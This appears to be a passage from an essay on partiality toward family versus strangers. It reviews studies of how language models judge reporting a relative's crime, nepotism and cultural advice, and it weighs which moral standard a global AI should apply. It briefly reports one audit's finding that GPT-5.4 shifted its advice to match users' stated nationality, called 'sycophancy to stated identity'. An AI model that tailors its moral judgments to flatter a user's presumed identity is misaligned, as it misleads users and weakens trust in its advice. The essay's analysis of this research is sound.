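Rosa can answer that she can't fix the courts by herself. If she hires the stranger while everyone else hires cousins, she takes the risk and the courts stay as they are. That is a fair defence of hiring her cousin, but not of opposing reform. She can still vote for honest judges, pay the taxes that fund them, and reconsider whom she hires when the courts improve.

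Weak institutions can justify a good deal of private reliance on kin, but they give officials much less excuse for bending rules. A judge who favours his nephew in a ruling cannot defend it by pointing to weak courts, because the ruling is itself a failure of the court.

### Does a belief lose authority once we explain it?

Some people think these explanations discredit partiality. Suppose a man believes his brother deserves more than a stranger, and he believes this only because his ancestors grew rice. The belief could still be true, but he would hold it either way, so the fact that he holds it is not evidence for it.

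At most, this argument can show that the man needs a better reason for his belief than his own conviction, not that the belief is false. He may have a better reason, such as gratitude for what his brother has done for him.

The argument also applies to impartial outlooks. If Schulz and colleagues are right, a Dutch manager who refuses to favour her cousin owes her attitude partly to medieval marriage rules. They attribute those rules to the Church's obsession with incest, not to a discovery about how much strangers matter. An article from the American Historical Association traces the theory to the anthropologist Jack Goody and describes how property passed from families to the Church as kinship weakened. If the man's belief is discredited because it comes from rice farming, then hers is also discredited because it comes from incest rules and the transfer of property to the Church.

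A person who gives his mother and a stranger equal weight has made a moral judgement, just as a person who gives his mother more has. Either judgement could be an accident of upbringing, so both need explaining, though a defender of impartiality might argue that only bias does.

Neither belief is only an accident of history, though. Mohists argued for impartial care in China centuries before the Christian Church existed. Most of the disagreement in the Global Universalism Survey is between people in the same country, who largely share its history. People also give reasons for their views, and we can judge those reasons without knowing their ancestors' marriage customs.

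Some causes help to justify the beliefs they produce. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who co-operate under fair institutions come to owe each other things they do not owe foreigners. If he was right, living in a democracy changes people's obligations as well as their opinions. Similarly, a rice farmer whose neighbours help to flood his fields owes them help in return, which is a good reason to put them before strangers. His granddaughter, who works in an office in Shanghai, may have inherited his loyalties, but her neighbours do not give her this kind of help, so she would need a different reason to keep those loyalties.

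## What standard do today's AI models apply?

In tests, language models have favoured following rules over protecting relatives. If a woman in Shanghai asked in English whether it was right to report her brother for a crime, most models would probably say yes. Their advice on family conflicts has also tended to put the user's own wishes first. Researchers know much less about how models weigh a relative against a stranger when nobody has broken a law, which is the question Confucians and Mohists mostly argued about.

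### Would a model report a relative?

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test much like the case of the stolen sheep. The researchers gave short dilemmas to six models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. In each dilemma, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. The crimes have four levels of severity. For example, the assaults range from a shove in a hallway to an attack that puts the victim in hospital with fractures, and the frauds range from $20 to $20,000 in false expenses.

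The researchers asked the model three yes-or-no questions about every combination of crime and relationship, and it had to give a reason for each answer. They worded each question 27 ways for each combination, which made 1,296 prompts.

| Question | Typical share of "yes" answers | Influence of closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | Above 90% | Slight |
| Do people report it? | About 50% | Strong |
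| Do you report it? | Above 90% | Slight |

In one case, a man breaks into a house and steals the valuables, and his best friend finds out. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him is right because "personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act". Asked whether people report such a friend, it answered no, citing loyalty and the pain of betraying someone close. The strict verdict therefore reflects how little weight the model gives loyalty, rather than a failure to represent it.

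The models also look stricter than the Americans who hesitated to report a brother even when he was clearly guilty.

But someone who answers "yes" to the first question can think it right to report a brother and also think it acceptable to keep quiet. The models' answers conflict with Confucius if he thought Upright Gong acted wrongly. But the researchers didn't ask whether silence is wrong, so the answers don't show that the models would call it wrong for a son to say nothing.

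The third question is also oddly worded. The prompt describes a witness whose parent or friend is the culprit, then asks what "you" would do, so a model could answer as the witness or as an outsider with no tie to the culprit. DeepSeek gave a usable answer to only 82 per cent of these prompts, while the other models each answered at least 99 per cent usably.

The yes-or-no format also rules out the advice that many people would give first, such as talking to the brother or persuading him to return what he took. A model that answers "yes" in a test might give that advice in a real conversation. All the prompts were in English.

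The figure of about 50 per cent is only the models' estimate of how people would behave. To check it, four people judged 80 of the cases, but they judged whether each crime *should* be reported, so we can't tell from their answers whether half of all witnesses would stay silent.

Not every model is this strict. The researchers also tested four versions of OLMo, an open model, that differed in size and later training. The share of "yes" answers to "Is it right to report it?" ranged from 58 to 99 per cent. How firm a model is about rules seems to depend partly on its developers' choices, so they could presumably make it more or less strict.

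### Impartial concern in older models

A model that refuses to cover for a brother might still value his welfare above a stranger's. The best-known test of whether models value everyone's welfare equally is now fairly old. For *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how utilitarian people are. Five of its statements cover "impartial beneficence", the willingness to promote everyone's good even when it requires personal sacrifice. Models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the answers over six versions of the instructions.

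| Respondent | Average score for impartial beneficence |
|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.49 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023 version) | 4.78 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 |
| Ordinary people | 3.65 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 3.15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence. The small models do, but GPT-4 matched the human average, and Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus fell below it. The human average comes from 282 people, most of them college-educated. A much larger survey in ten Latin American countries produced a similar average of 3.88.

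High scores don't necessarily mean indifference to family. One of the statements is that it is wrong to keep money you don't need if you could donate it to an effective cause. A woman could agree and give away all her spare money, but only after paying for her mother's care. The scale measures views on both how much people should sacrifice and how evenly they should care, so a low score might come from doubts about either.

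A model's scores can also change when it confers with copies of itself. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in groups of two or three. All six models became more willing to accept harming one person to help many, at least in some groups. Some also became more impartial, endorsing the greater overall good even when it went to strangers rather than familiar people. A company that lets several copies of a model confer may therefore get a different standard from the one it found when testing a single copy.

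Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers could also shift with smaller changes, such as calling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Marraffini and colleagues reduced this problem by varying and reversing their answer scales, but they tested models that developers have long since replaced.

### Advice to users in ten countries

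A global AI might have one default standard and still give different advice to a Nigerian and a German. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this by giving ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad but ageing parents at home. In another, a newly married woman's husband wants her to give up her job. In a third, an employee knows that the manager has made a bad decision.

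For nine countries, each dilemma came in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. American users got a single version, in English with no country named. This produced 840 responses. Two other AI models then scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with results from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll.

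On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. Averaging the published scores for each country gives this picture:

| Country | Survey figure | Advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 3.96 | +1.20 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.65 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.13 | +0.89 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.22 | +0.71 |
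| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.87 | +0.53 |
| Mexico | 3.52 | 3.69 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | −0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but India's gap is the fifth largest. The models did not give everyone the same advice. Indian users received the least individualist advice, which scored almost exactly in the middle of the scale.

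The study's design explains part of Nigeria's gap. Because the "local language" there was English, a third of the Nigerian prompts were identical to the American ones and did not indicate that the user was Nigerian. Excluding those prompts only reduces the gap to about 1.7, so they are not the main explanation.

#### Do the survey figures match the dilemmas?

The bigger problem is that Jeripity Venkata used only five survey items as the yardstick for ten dilemmas. An item on authority covered quitting a degree that one's parents chose, challenging a manager and questioning a doctor. An item on religion covered seeing a therapist against the family's wishes. Nobody would infer people's views on therapy from their views on religion, though the two may well be related.

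As a check, GPT-4o matched the dilemmas to the same five items and chose the same item for seven of the ten. This shows only that the original choices were not unusual, since two judges can agree on the least bad item even when none fits well.

The audit's item numbers may not match their labels. In the World Values Survey's questionnaire, Q45, which the audit uses for divorce, appears to be about greater respect for authority, and Q71, which it uses for authority, appears to be about confidence in the government. If so, several of the comparisons are with the wrong opinions.

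Some of the survey figures are also implausible. China's figure for authority is exactly 1.00 and Japan's for religion is exactly 5.00. According to the audit, such figures mean that a country's average is at the end of the item's answer scale. That could happen only if every respondent gave the same extreme answer. The calculation probably set the most extreme countries to 1 and 5 and placed the others in between. A survey figure of 2 would then mean "near the collectivist end of the countries surveyed", while an advice score of 2 means "fairly collectivist advice", so subtracting one from the other makes little sense.

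The reversal for Japan may be a product of this scaling. Japan's survey figure is 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice on those could be more individualist than the survey. Japanese users received about the same advice as Chinese and Mexican users. Jeripity Venkata attributes the reversal to an outdated stereotype of group-minded Japan that models have absorbed. The models may have absorbed such a stereotype, since they gave Japanese users less individualist advice than they gave Americans, but the comparison with the survey is poor evidence for it.

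#### Who scored the advice?

No human scored the responses. The two AI judges' scores correlated at 0.575, so either judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. The judges knew which country each user came from, so they may have scored the same sentence differently for a Nigerian and an American. Both may also share the leanings of the models they were judging.

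Comparing pieces of advice with each other is safer than comparing them with the survey, because it doesn't depend on the survey's items. These comparisons suggest that the models leaned towards individual choice in most countries and adjusted their advice when users named their country. The advice also varied by topic: one judge's scores for personal autonomy averaged about 4.6 out of 5, but the models tended to advise caution about challenging a manager.

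#### Individualism is not impartiality

In nearly all the dilemmas, the user's own wishes conflict with those of family, community or a superior, so even a perfect version of this audit would mostly measure how models weigh the user against these others, rather than partiality towards kin. For example, advising an eldest son to take a job abroad favours him over his parents but does nothing for strangers. This conflict is closer to Mencius's dispute with Yang Zhu, whose motto was "act for oneself", than to his dispute with Mozi.

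Only one dilemma sets family against outsiders. In it, the user has discovered that a close relative is doing serious and continuing harm to people outside the family. Reporting the relative could stop the harm but would bring shame and pain to everyone at home. This was one of eight topics on which the advice leaned individualist compared with the survey, but Jeripity Venkata gives no separate figure for it in the text.

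The label "individualist" doesn't fit advice to report a relative in order to protect strangers. Fu Tun wasn't putting himself first when he had his own son executed under Mohist law. The comparison figure is a poor match too, because it comes from an item labelled "obedience", which the audit also used for the eldest child who wants to move abroad. The prompt biases the answer by saying that silence makes the user complicit. The audit therefore can't show whether models' advice to a Nigerian favours relatives less than other Nigerians' advice would.

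### Does the language of the question matter?

People who ask for advice rarely state their nationality, but the language they write in can hint at it. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, language had only a small effect once the country was known. Writing in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice about 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's about 0.14 points more individualist, with no clear difference for GPT-5.4.

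An earlier study, *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), found a more consistent pattern. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang put the same questions in English and Chinese to OpenAI's GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose between pairs of circles whose overlap represented closeness to family, friends, relatives and colleagues. Both models' answers put more weight on relationships and the group in Chinese than in English. Telling a model in English to assume the role of a Chinese person moved its answers in the same direction.

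These questions measure closeness and conformity. A person can draw heavily overlapping circles for herself and her brother and still refuse to lie for him, so the study doesn't show that Chinese prompts make models more willing to bend rules for family.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, doubt that the pattern is general. They point out that Lu and his colleagues tested two models with only 4 to 12 items on each task. They ran similar experiments on eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE, with 30 to 60 items in each of the main experiments. The language of the prompt had no overall effect, though a few models were sensitive to it on particular tasks, none of them consistently. *Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish their criticism, saying it did not fundamentally challenge the original conclusions.

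Sun and Wang tested a broader sample of models but did not repeat the original study exactly. The original test items were not public, so they wrote new ones, and they required the models to justify each answer. In one experiment, they told the models to respond as "an average Chinese person" in both languages. This could easily hide an effect of language, since playing a Chinese role already shifts the answers. The evidence suggests that Chinese prompts made some models' answers more group-minded on some questions, but it does not justify expecting the same from a new model without testing it.

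Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models in six languages and checked which moral words in a dilemma went with a verdict of "permissible". When a dilemma contained words about loyalty, the models were less likely to give that verdict in English, Chinese and Russian, but more likely to give it in Hindi.

This pattern probably doesn't reflect Indian views on family loyalty, because the models' verdicts in Hindi rarely matched those of native speakers. When Farid and colleagues measured this agreement, the models scored 0.75 out of 1 in English and 0.32 in Hindi, their worst result. Links between moral values and verdicts were also sparse and inconsistent in the dilemmas that came from native speakers.

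### Nepotism in nine languages

Powdthavee looked at favouritism more directly, testing whether models judge rule-breaking more leniently in the languages of countries with weak institutions, as the second-best argument might suggest. Six models rated how acceptable various acts were, from 1 to 5, in nine languages ranging from Danish to Bengali. Three stories were about kinship versus merit: a manager hires a relative over a better candidate, a procurement officer gives a contract to a friend's company, and a school admits the child of a close family friend ahead of stronger applicants.

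Each story had two main versions. One was vague about whether institutions worked or how things would turn out, and the other was explicit. For every story, Powdthavee averaged the ratings in each language and calculated how far the nine averages spread apart, using the standard deviation. Averaging those spreads over the three stories of each type gives the following figures:

| Type of story | Spread across languages, vague version | Spread, explicit version |
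|---|---|---|
| Paying off officials | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Political protest | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Tax evasion | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whistleblowing | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Kinship versus merit | 0.08 | 0.08 |

All these differences are small on a five-point scale. In the vague version, the kinship-versus-merit cases varied least. The spread was 0.040 for hiring a relative and 0.047 for the friend's contract, but 0.156 for school admission.

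The explicit stories complicate this because the spread for hiring a relative rose nearly fourfold, to 0.158, while the spread for school admission fell to 0.043. The explicit hiring story mentions that family loyalty matters in the manager's society and that the relative needs the job. Those details may have brought out differences between languages, but one story isn't enough to establish that.

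We also can't infer from the spread which standard the models applied. It would be low whether the models condemned nepotism or excused it, as long as they did the same in every language. The published comparison of story types covers how much the ratings differ, not how lenient they are.

All three characters are also giving away something that belongs to an organisation. Americans in an earlier experiment judged helpers by their role, and models might likewise agree about a manager's duties but differ about a private favour. As comparison cases, Powdthavee included stories in which someone keeps a friend's secret or hides a friend's mistake at work, but his table of spreads leaves them out.

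Chinese was an exception to the pattern he expected. Under the vague wording, the models' answers in Chinese were very close to their answers in Danish, although the two countries' institutions differ more than those of any other pair in the study. Writing in Chinese does not seem to be enough to get a Confucian answer, or even a typically Chinese one.

### Do models know what people elsewhere value?

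A model that adjusts its advice to a user's country relies on an estimate of what people there believe. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compares AI estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The full study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the same year.

*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers asked several GPT models how the average person in each country would rate statements about six values, including loyalty, authority and care. The models overestimated how much people cared about morality overall in Western countries such as Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Asking in local languages didn't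 remove them, and tests with Llama and Gemini models gave similar results.

Dolan reports that models underestimated how much people in most countries value equality and purity, and overestimated how much Westerners value care and authority. Dolan's account doesn't give the direction of the errors for loyalty, so we can't tell whether models overestimate or underestimate Nigerians' devotion to family. The human answers came from online surveys, so the "average" Nigerian in the data is probably better educated and better connected than most Nigerians.

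*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT models' default answers resembled the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers of GPT-4 and its successors closer to local values for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories.

Even with a more accurate picture, a model would still have to decide what advice to give. It might correctly predict that most of a user's neighbours would protect a brother and still tell her to report him, as the six models did in the whistleblower study.

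### Which kinds of partiality have researchers tested?

The coverage is uneven. Researchers have tested crime and public office more than the ordinary choices between family and strangers that most people face.

| Question for a model | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|
| Is it right to report a relative's crime? | Six models, in English, with yes-or-no answers |
| May a manager or official favour a relative or friend? | Six models in nine languages, but mainly on how far answers vary |
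| Should users put their family's wishes before their own? | Three models, for users in ten countries |
| Should everyone's welfare count equally? | Mostly general statements and older models |
| Should a witness lie in court for a friend? | None |
| May someone hide a relative from the police? | None |
| How should someone divide money between a relative and a stranger? | None |
| May a well-off family spend its surplus on itself while strangers go hungry? | None |

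The most recent commercial model in any of these studies is GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and newer models may well answer differently.

Two of the gaps would be easy to fill because people have already answered the questions. Researchers could give models the car dilemma and compare their answers with those of managers in 31 countries. They could also ask models how a user in China or Ethiopia ought to divide $1,000 between a friend and a stranger, and compare the answers with what people there chose when an interviewer asked what was morally right. Naming the country in half of the prompts would show how much models adapt their answers to it, and letting them answer at length would show whether they suggest a course of action that a yes-or-no answer would exclude.

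A model that splits the money equally between a friend and a stranger who are both comfortable might be applying equal concern, or might be avoiding a choice. To help distinguish these, the money question would need a second version in which only the stranger is hungry. A model that still splits the money equally in that case is not giving their welfare equal weight.

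## Which standard of partiality should a global AI apply?

Researchers can say that a model gives a hungry stranger too little weight only if they have first decided how much weight is right. Surveys can't settle this, because even a perfect record of what people in 60 countries believe wouldn't show whether a model should follow those beliefs. A developer has at least five options. Its model could apply one impartial standard to everybody, one graded standard to everybody, the norms of the user's country, or the user's own values. The fifth option is a layered standard, under which users decide whom to care for and give to, but the model applies fixed standards to rules, public office and harm to third parties.

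### Four requests

Four cases make the differences easier to see:

- Ines has $5,000 in savings. She asks whether to pay off her brother's credit card debt or give the money to a charity that helps strangers in much greater need.
- Omar manages a department in a public hospital. He asks the model to rank eight job applicants, one of whom is his nephew.
- Karin asks for a draft of a sworn statement that her friend was driving at 20 miles an hour. She was in the car and knows he was doing 35.
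- Paul tells an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as booking things online, to get him a specialist's appointment this week. Only one is left, and some of the other patients waiting are sicker than he is.

Ines only wants advice, and she will decide how to spend her own money. For Omar and Karin, the model would carry out part of the act itself, since its ranking could keep another applicant from getting the job and its draft could mislead a court. For Paul, the model would carry out the entire act.

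Advice and action need separate treatment because an AI can help Ines to be a good sister but has no relatives of its own to favour. Confucians traced graded love to a child's love for the people who raised it, and nobody raised a model in that way. Its duty to the user is the closest it has to a special obligation, and that duty comes from a role, like a lawyer's duty to a client. A lawyer should argue hard for her client but may not bribe the judge, however she feels about the client. A model could therefore give quite partial advice without being partial in its own acts, much as a marriage counsellor helps couples to put each other first without favouring any of them herself.

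| Standard | Ines's savings | Omar's nephew | Karin's statement | Paul's appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One impartial standard | Give to the strangers | Rank on merit | Refuse | Leave it for the sickest patient |
| One graded standard | Probably pay the debt | Rank on merit, since the post is public | Refuse, though silence for a close relative may be acceptable | Take it, unless someone else's need is far greater |
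| Norms of the user's country | Depends on the country | Depends on the country | Might write it where most people side with the friend | Depends on the country |
| The user's own values | Whatever Ines thinks right | Whatever Omar thinks right | Write it, if Karin puts loyalty first | Take it |
| Layered standard | Ines decides, knowing both needs | Rank on merit and tell Omar to declare the relationship | Refuse | Take it only within the clinic's rules |

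### One rule for everyone

A company that serves people everywhere has no reason to care more about Ines's brother than about anybody else's. If its model told every user to put family first, most of the benefit would go to people whose relatives have money and use AI. The orphans and childless old people the Mohists wanted to support would have no relative asking a model how to help them. This is a good argument for a single impartial standard.

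But few people could live by the advice. Applied strictly, the standard would require the model to tell a daughter to stop paying for her mother's physiotherapy if the money could save a life elsewhere. Judging by the 60-country survey, this would override a moral view common in nearly every country.

OpenAI raises a related worry in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument is about obeying instructions, but a company that told everyone how much to give away would be in much the same position.

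A defender of the impartial standard can reply, as later Mohists did, that equal concern permits unequal help. The daughter knows what her mother needs, and everyone may do better in a society where children look after their own parents. That reply probably justifies the physiotherapy, but it doesn't justify Ines favoring her brother, because a charity can reach people in greater need as easily as she can reach him.

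A single graded standard would suit Ines better. The model would encourage her to care about strangers but accept that her brother comes first, as people in most of the world believe. However, somebody has to choose the grades, and nothing in the *Mencius* helps to choose a specific ratio. The average Chinese answers to the money question imply a ratio of about 2.8. Suppose the developer used that ratio, and the $5,000 would do the strangers five times as much good as it would do her brother. The model should then tell Ines to give the money to the strangers, because 5 is more than 2.8. If the developer chose a ratio of 10, the model should tell her to pay the debt.

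A Confucian would say that no decent person makes this calculation. A good sister considers how desperate her brother is, what he has done for her and whether he will run up the same debt again. That is sensible, but Ines knows these things and the model mostly lacks this information. The case for letting her decide therefore gets stronger as graded love requires more judgement.

A uniform graded standard could also harm a man who left home to escape a violent father, if the model told him what sons owe their fathers. Grading obligations by the care people have given, rather than by blood, would avoid most such cases, but the model would need to know even more about the family.

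Either uniform standard might make the world's cultures more alike. Jeripity Venkata fears that models are already doing this by nudging people in collectivist societies towards individualism. In his audit, the average leanings of Claude and GPT-5.4 were almost identical, so a user who disliked one model's advice would have gained little by switching to the other.

How much a uniform standard takes away from a culture depends on the subject. A uniform refusal to write false testimony takes away little from any culture, since courts already forbid it. Uniform advice about whether an eldest son may move abroad, or how much of his wages he should send home, would affect people's lives much more. Uniformity is therefore easier to defend for rules such as the ban on false testimony than for advice about how people should care for their families.

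### Matching the user's country

The effects of a choice depend on a country's circumstances. A model that did not account for the lack of state pensions in some countries would give bad advice there, even by an impartial standard.

A model should clearly give facts that apply in the user's country, such as whether a court there could make a woman testify against her father. Adapting its moral judgments to local opinion is harder to justify. If the model followed the national figures for the car dilemma, it would write Karin's statement if she lived in Caracas and refuse if she lived in Zurich, even though the pedestrian would be just as badly hurt in either city. And if a Venezuelan driver hit a Swiss pedestrian, the model would have to decide which country's figures to follow.

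Nationality explained only 8.4 per cent of the variation in the 60-country survey, so it is a poor guide to what a user believes. A model that matched everyone to a national average would push many users towards a view they don't hold. It would preserve the differences between countries but reduce the larger differences within them.

Dissenters within families would lose the most if a global AI matched national opinion. The largest gap in Jeripity Venkata's audit, 1.85 points on a five-point scale, was on a question from a newly married woman whose husband wants her to quit her job. A developer could close that gap by having the model advise more such women to stop working. The audit's survey figures are unreliable, but even accurate figures would mainly show what other people, including other husbands, think she should do.

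More precise labels would help a little. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object in *CultureConverse* that country labels hide differences between subgroups. They simulate users from 58 subgroups in ten East and Southeast Asian regions, such as Chinese Singaporeans who practise Taoism or Buddhism. Such a label is better evidence of a user's funeral customs than "Singapore" is, but it still doesn't show what a particular daughter thinks she owes her mother.

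#### Should a Chinese child defy a parent?

Some researchers have already written local norms of family loyalty into a test. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) tested 13 models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, such as what to do when parents fight. In one part, they told the models that the child lived in China, India, Nigeria or Pakistan. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored how well each answer suited the country, using rules the researchers had compiled from public sources, including Pew and UNICEF.

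Most of the rules concern local facts. For example, answers for Chinese children should include grandparents among trusted adults, because grandparents often raise them, and should not refer a suicidal child to an American phone line. But one rule, citing filial piety, requires the judge to penalise answers about family conflict that "coach the child to defy or directly confront parents" and to prefer ways of seeking help that save face. The Indian rules similarly penalise telling a child to "stand up to" an elder.

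There is a reasonable case for the Chinese rule. An eight-year-old can't move out, and confronting an angry father may make things worse, while talking privately to a grandmother may help. The rules are strict about abuse, self-harm and danger, and Arif and colleagues checked each one against child-safety requirements that apply everywhere. Read this way, the rule is about how a child should get help and doesn't imply that parents are always right.

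But a child may have good reason to defy a parent even when nobody is in danger. Suppose a girl's brother breaks a school window, and their father tells her to say that a classmate did it. The best advice may simply be to tell him no. If the judge knew that the girl lived in China, it might deduct points for that advice, although the classmate would be wrongly blamed in any country. Under the general rules on school conduct, the judge should reward answers that discourage framing classmates, so an answer could satisfy both rules by suggesting that the girl refuse politely or ask her grandmother to speak to her father. That would also be good Confucian advice, since Confucius expected children to correct their parents respectfully. But a model trained on such scores could learn to avoid disagreeing with parents, even when that would harm someone like the classmate.

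This could happen because Arif and colleagues also used the rules to train a model, KIDLlama. They then asked three people from each country to compare its answers to 50 questions with a rival model's, choosing the better answer or calling it a tie. Pairs of Chinese annotators agreed 62 per cent of the time, while pairs of Nigerian annotators agreed 33 per cent of the time, as we would expect if they had chosen among the three options at random. One Nigerian preferred KIDLlama's answer in 6 per cent of cases, and the other two preferred it in about 60 per cent.

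Yet all 13 models in the main test got their highest scores for cultural fit in Nigeria. A model can evidently score well on rules about Nigerians without giving advice that Nigerians agree on. Arif and colleagues accept that there is no single cultural "gold standard" and do not claim that the annotators' preferences validate every rule.

Of 65 answers to questions in which a parent or other family member might be causing the harm, about a quarter recommended going to a parent or relative without ruling out the one who might be responsible, and only 31 per cent clearly suggested an adult outside the situation. The questions named no country and did not show that the user was a child. A rule that encourages deference to parents could make this mistake more common unless the model learns the exceptions equally well.

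### The user's own values

If people in the same country disagree so much, an AI could ask users what they believe. Ines may think she owes her brother everything, or that she has already rescued him often enough. Either way, she knows more about her family than a developer does, and she has to live with her decision.

OpenAI comes closest to this standard. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which it published on 29 October 2026, organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

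Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model may raise things a user has overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A model following this guidance could tell Ines what the charity would do with $5,000, or suggest that her brother ask his bank for a lower interest rate. It should then leave the choice to her.

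A user's nationality does not establish their values. GPT-5.4's advice followed the country that users named, which Jeripity Venkata criticizes as "sycophancy to stated identity". A woman who writes "I am from India" may have mentioned it because she disagrees with views common there.

The standard fails when the user's decision harms somebody else. The other seven applicants never agreed that Omar's feelings about his nephew should decide who gets the job, and the pedestrian never agreed to Karin's view of friendship. If the model adopts the user's values, it gives these people's claims only as much weight as the user does.

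OpenAI doesn't go that far. The previous version of the Spec listed preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals (OpenAI, 2025). Under the new version, according to Newsroom America, models are meant to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of people affected. Mowshowitz adds that the new version puts more emphasis on violations of the law when it explains the rules that only OpenAI can set. Karin should therefore get no statement.

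Omar's case is less certain. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that the guidance on social norms is new. If the relevant norms are those of recruitment, they support ranking on merit, but if they are the customs of Omar's country, the model may return to matching users by nationality, with the problems that brings.

Paul's appointment raises a related problem. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now lets users explicitly override its principle on controlling and communicating side effects. He reports a Claude model's assessment that the change makes no practical difference. But if a sicker patient's longer wait counts as a side effect, Paul might be able to tell his agent to ignore it. These documents also describe how models are intended to behave, and Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's admission that models now in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

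Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. The contrast is a little like the one between Mohists, who wanted a standard outside the person, and Confucians, who relied on the judgement of a cultivated person. Good character doesn't settle the question of partiality either, since a person of good character could pay her brother's debt or give to the strangers. In practice, Claude may tend to leave such choices to the user. Jeripity Venkata cites Anthropic's study of about 308,000 conversations, in which Claude expressed values in roughly 35 per cent of exchanges and emphasised personal autonomy.

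China's interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent discrimination. The official list of these values includes equality, justice, the rule of law and friendliness, but not filial piety. A model could comply with the rules without applying Confucian graded love, and the rules would give it some reason to rank Omar's nephew on merit.

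### The layered standard

Under the layered standard, the model's response depends mainly on who loses from the user's partiality. Ines would be giving away her own money. Omar would be giving away a job that belongs to the hospital, and Karin would be depriving the court and the pedestrian of the truth. The model therefore leaves Ines's choice to her and refuses to help with the other two.

The main advantage of this standard is that a developer doesn't have to decide how much weight a brother should get. People who would give a brother three times the weight of a stranger, ten times, or no extra weight can agree that a witness should not lie about how fast the brother was driving. The standard also separates deceiving other people from giving the user poor advice, which researchers sometimes combine. In one of Tan and colleagues' simulated conversations, a Singaporean woman who works night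 shifts has to hold funeral rites for her mother in a small flat. The judge's list of unsafe suggestions includes hiding the death from her employer and skipping the rites. Hiding the death would deceive her employer, while skipping the rites would only be poor advice for this woman, because she wants to hold them. Another daughter might decide to do without the rites, and a model should be free to help her.

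One objection is that the line between the layers is unclear. Suppose Omar owns a shop instead of working for a hospital. He may want to hire his nephew because he trusts him, and the shop is his. The model can help him write the contract. But if Omar has advertised the job and eight people have applied in good faith, the model still shouldn't put the nephew first and call that a ranking on merit. Omar can hire his nephew without the false ranking, and he may also want to know what he would give up by choosing him.

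Silence is harder to classify. If a woman has seen her brother shoplift and asks whether she must report him, the model can explain the law, urge her to make him return the goods, and let her decide whether to report him. It should refuse to write him an alibi. But if her brother is beating his son, her silence allows the beatings to continue, and the model should press her to get the boy help. "Third parties" must therefore include members of the user's own family.

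These cases show that the layered standard requires judgement, but so do the alternatives. Its advantage is that it depends on who will be harmed and whose resources are being used, which users can often clarify when asked, so a model doesn't have to guess how much love a user ought to feel.

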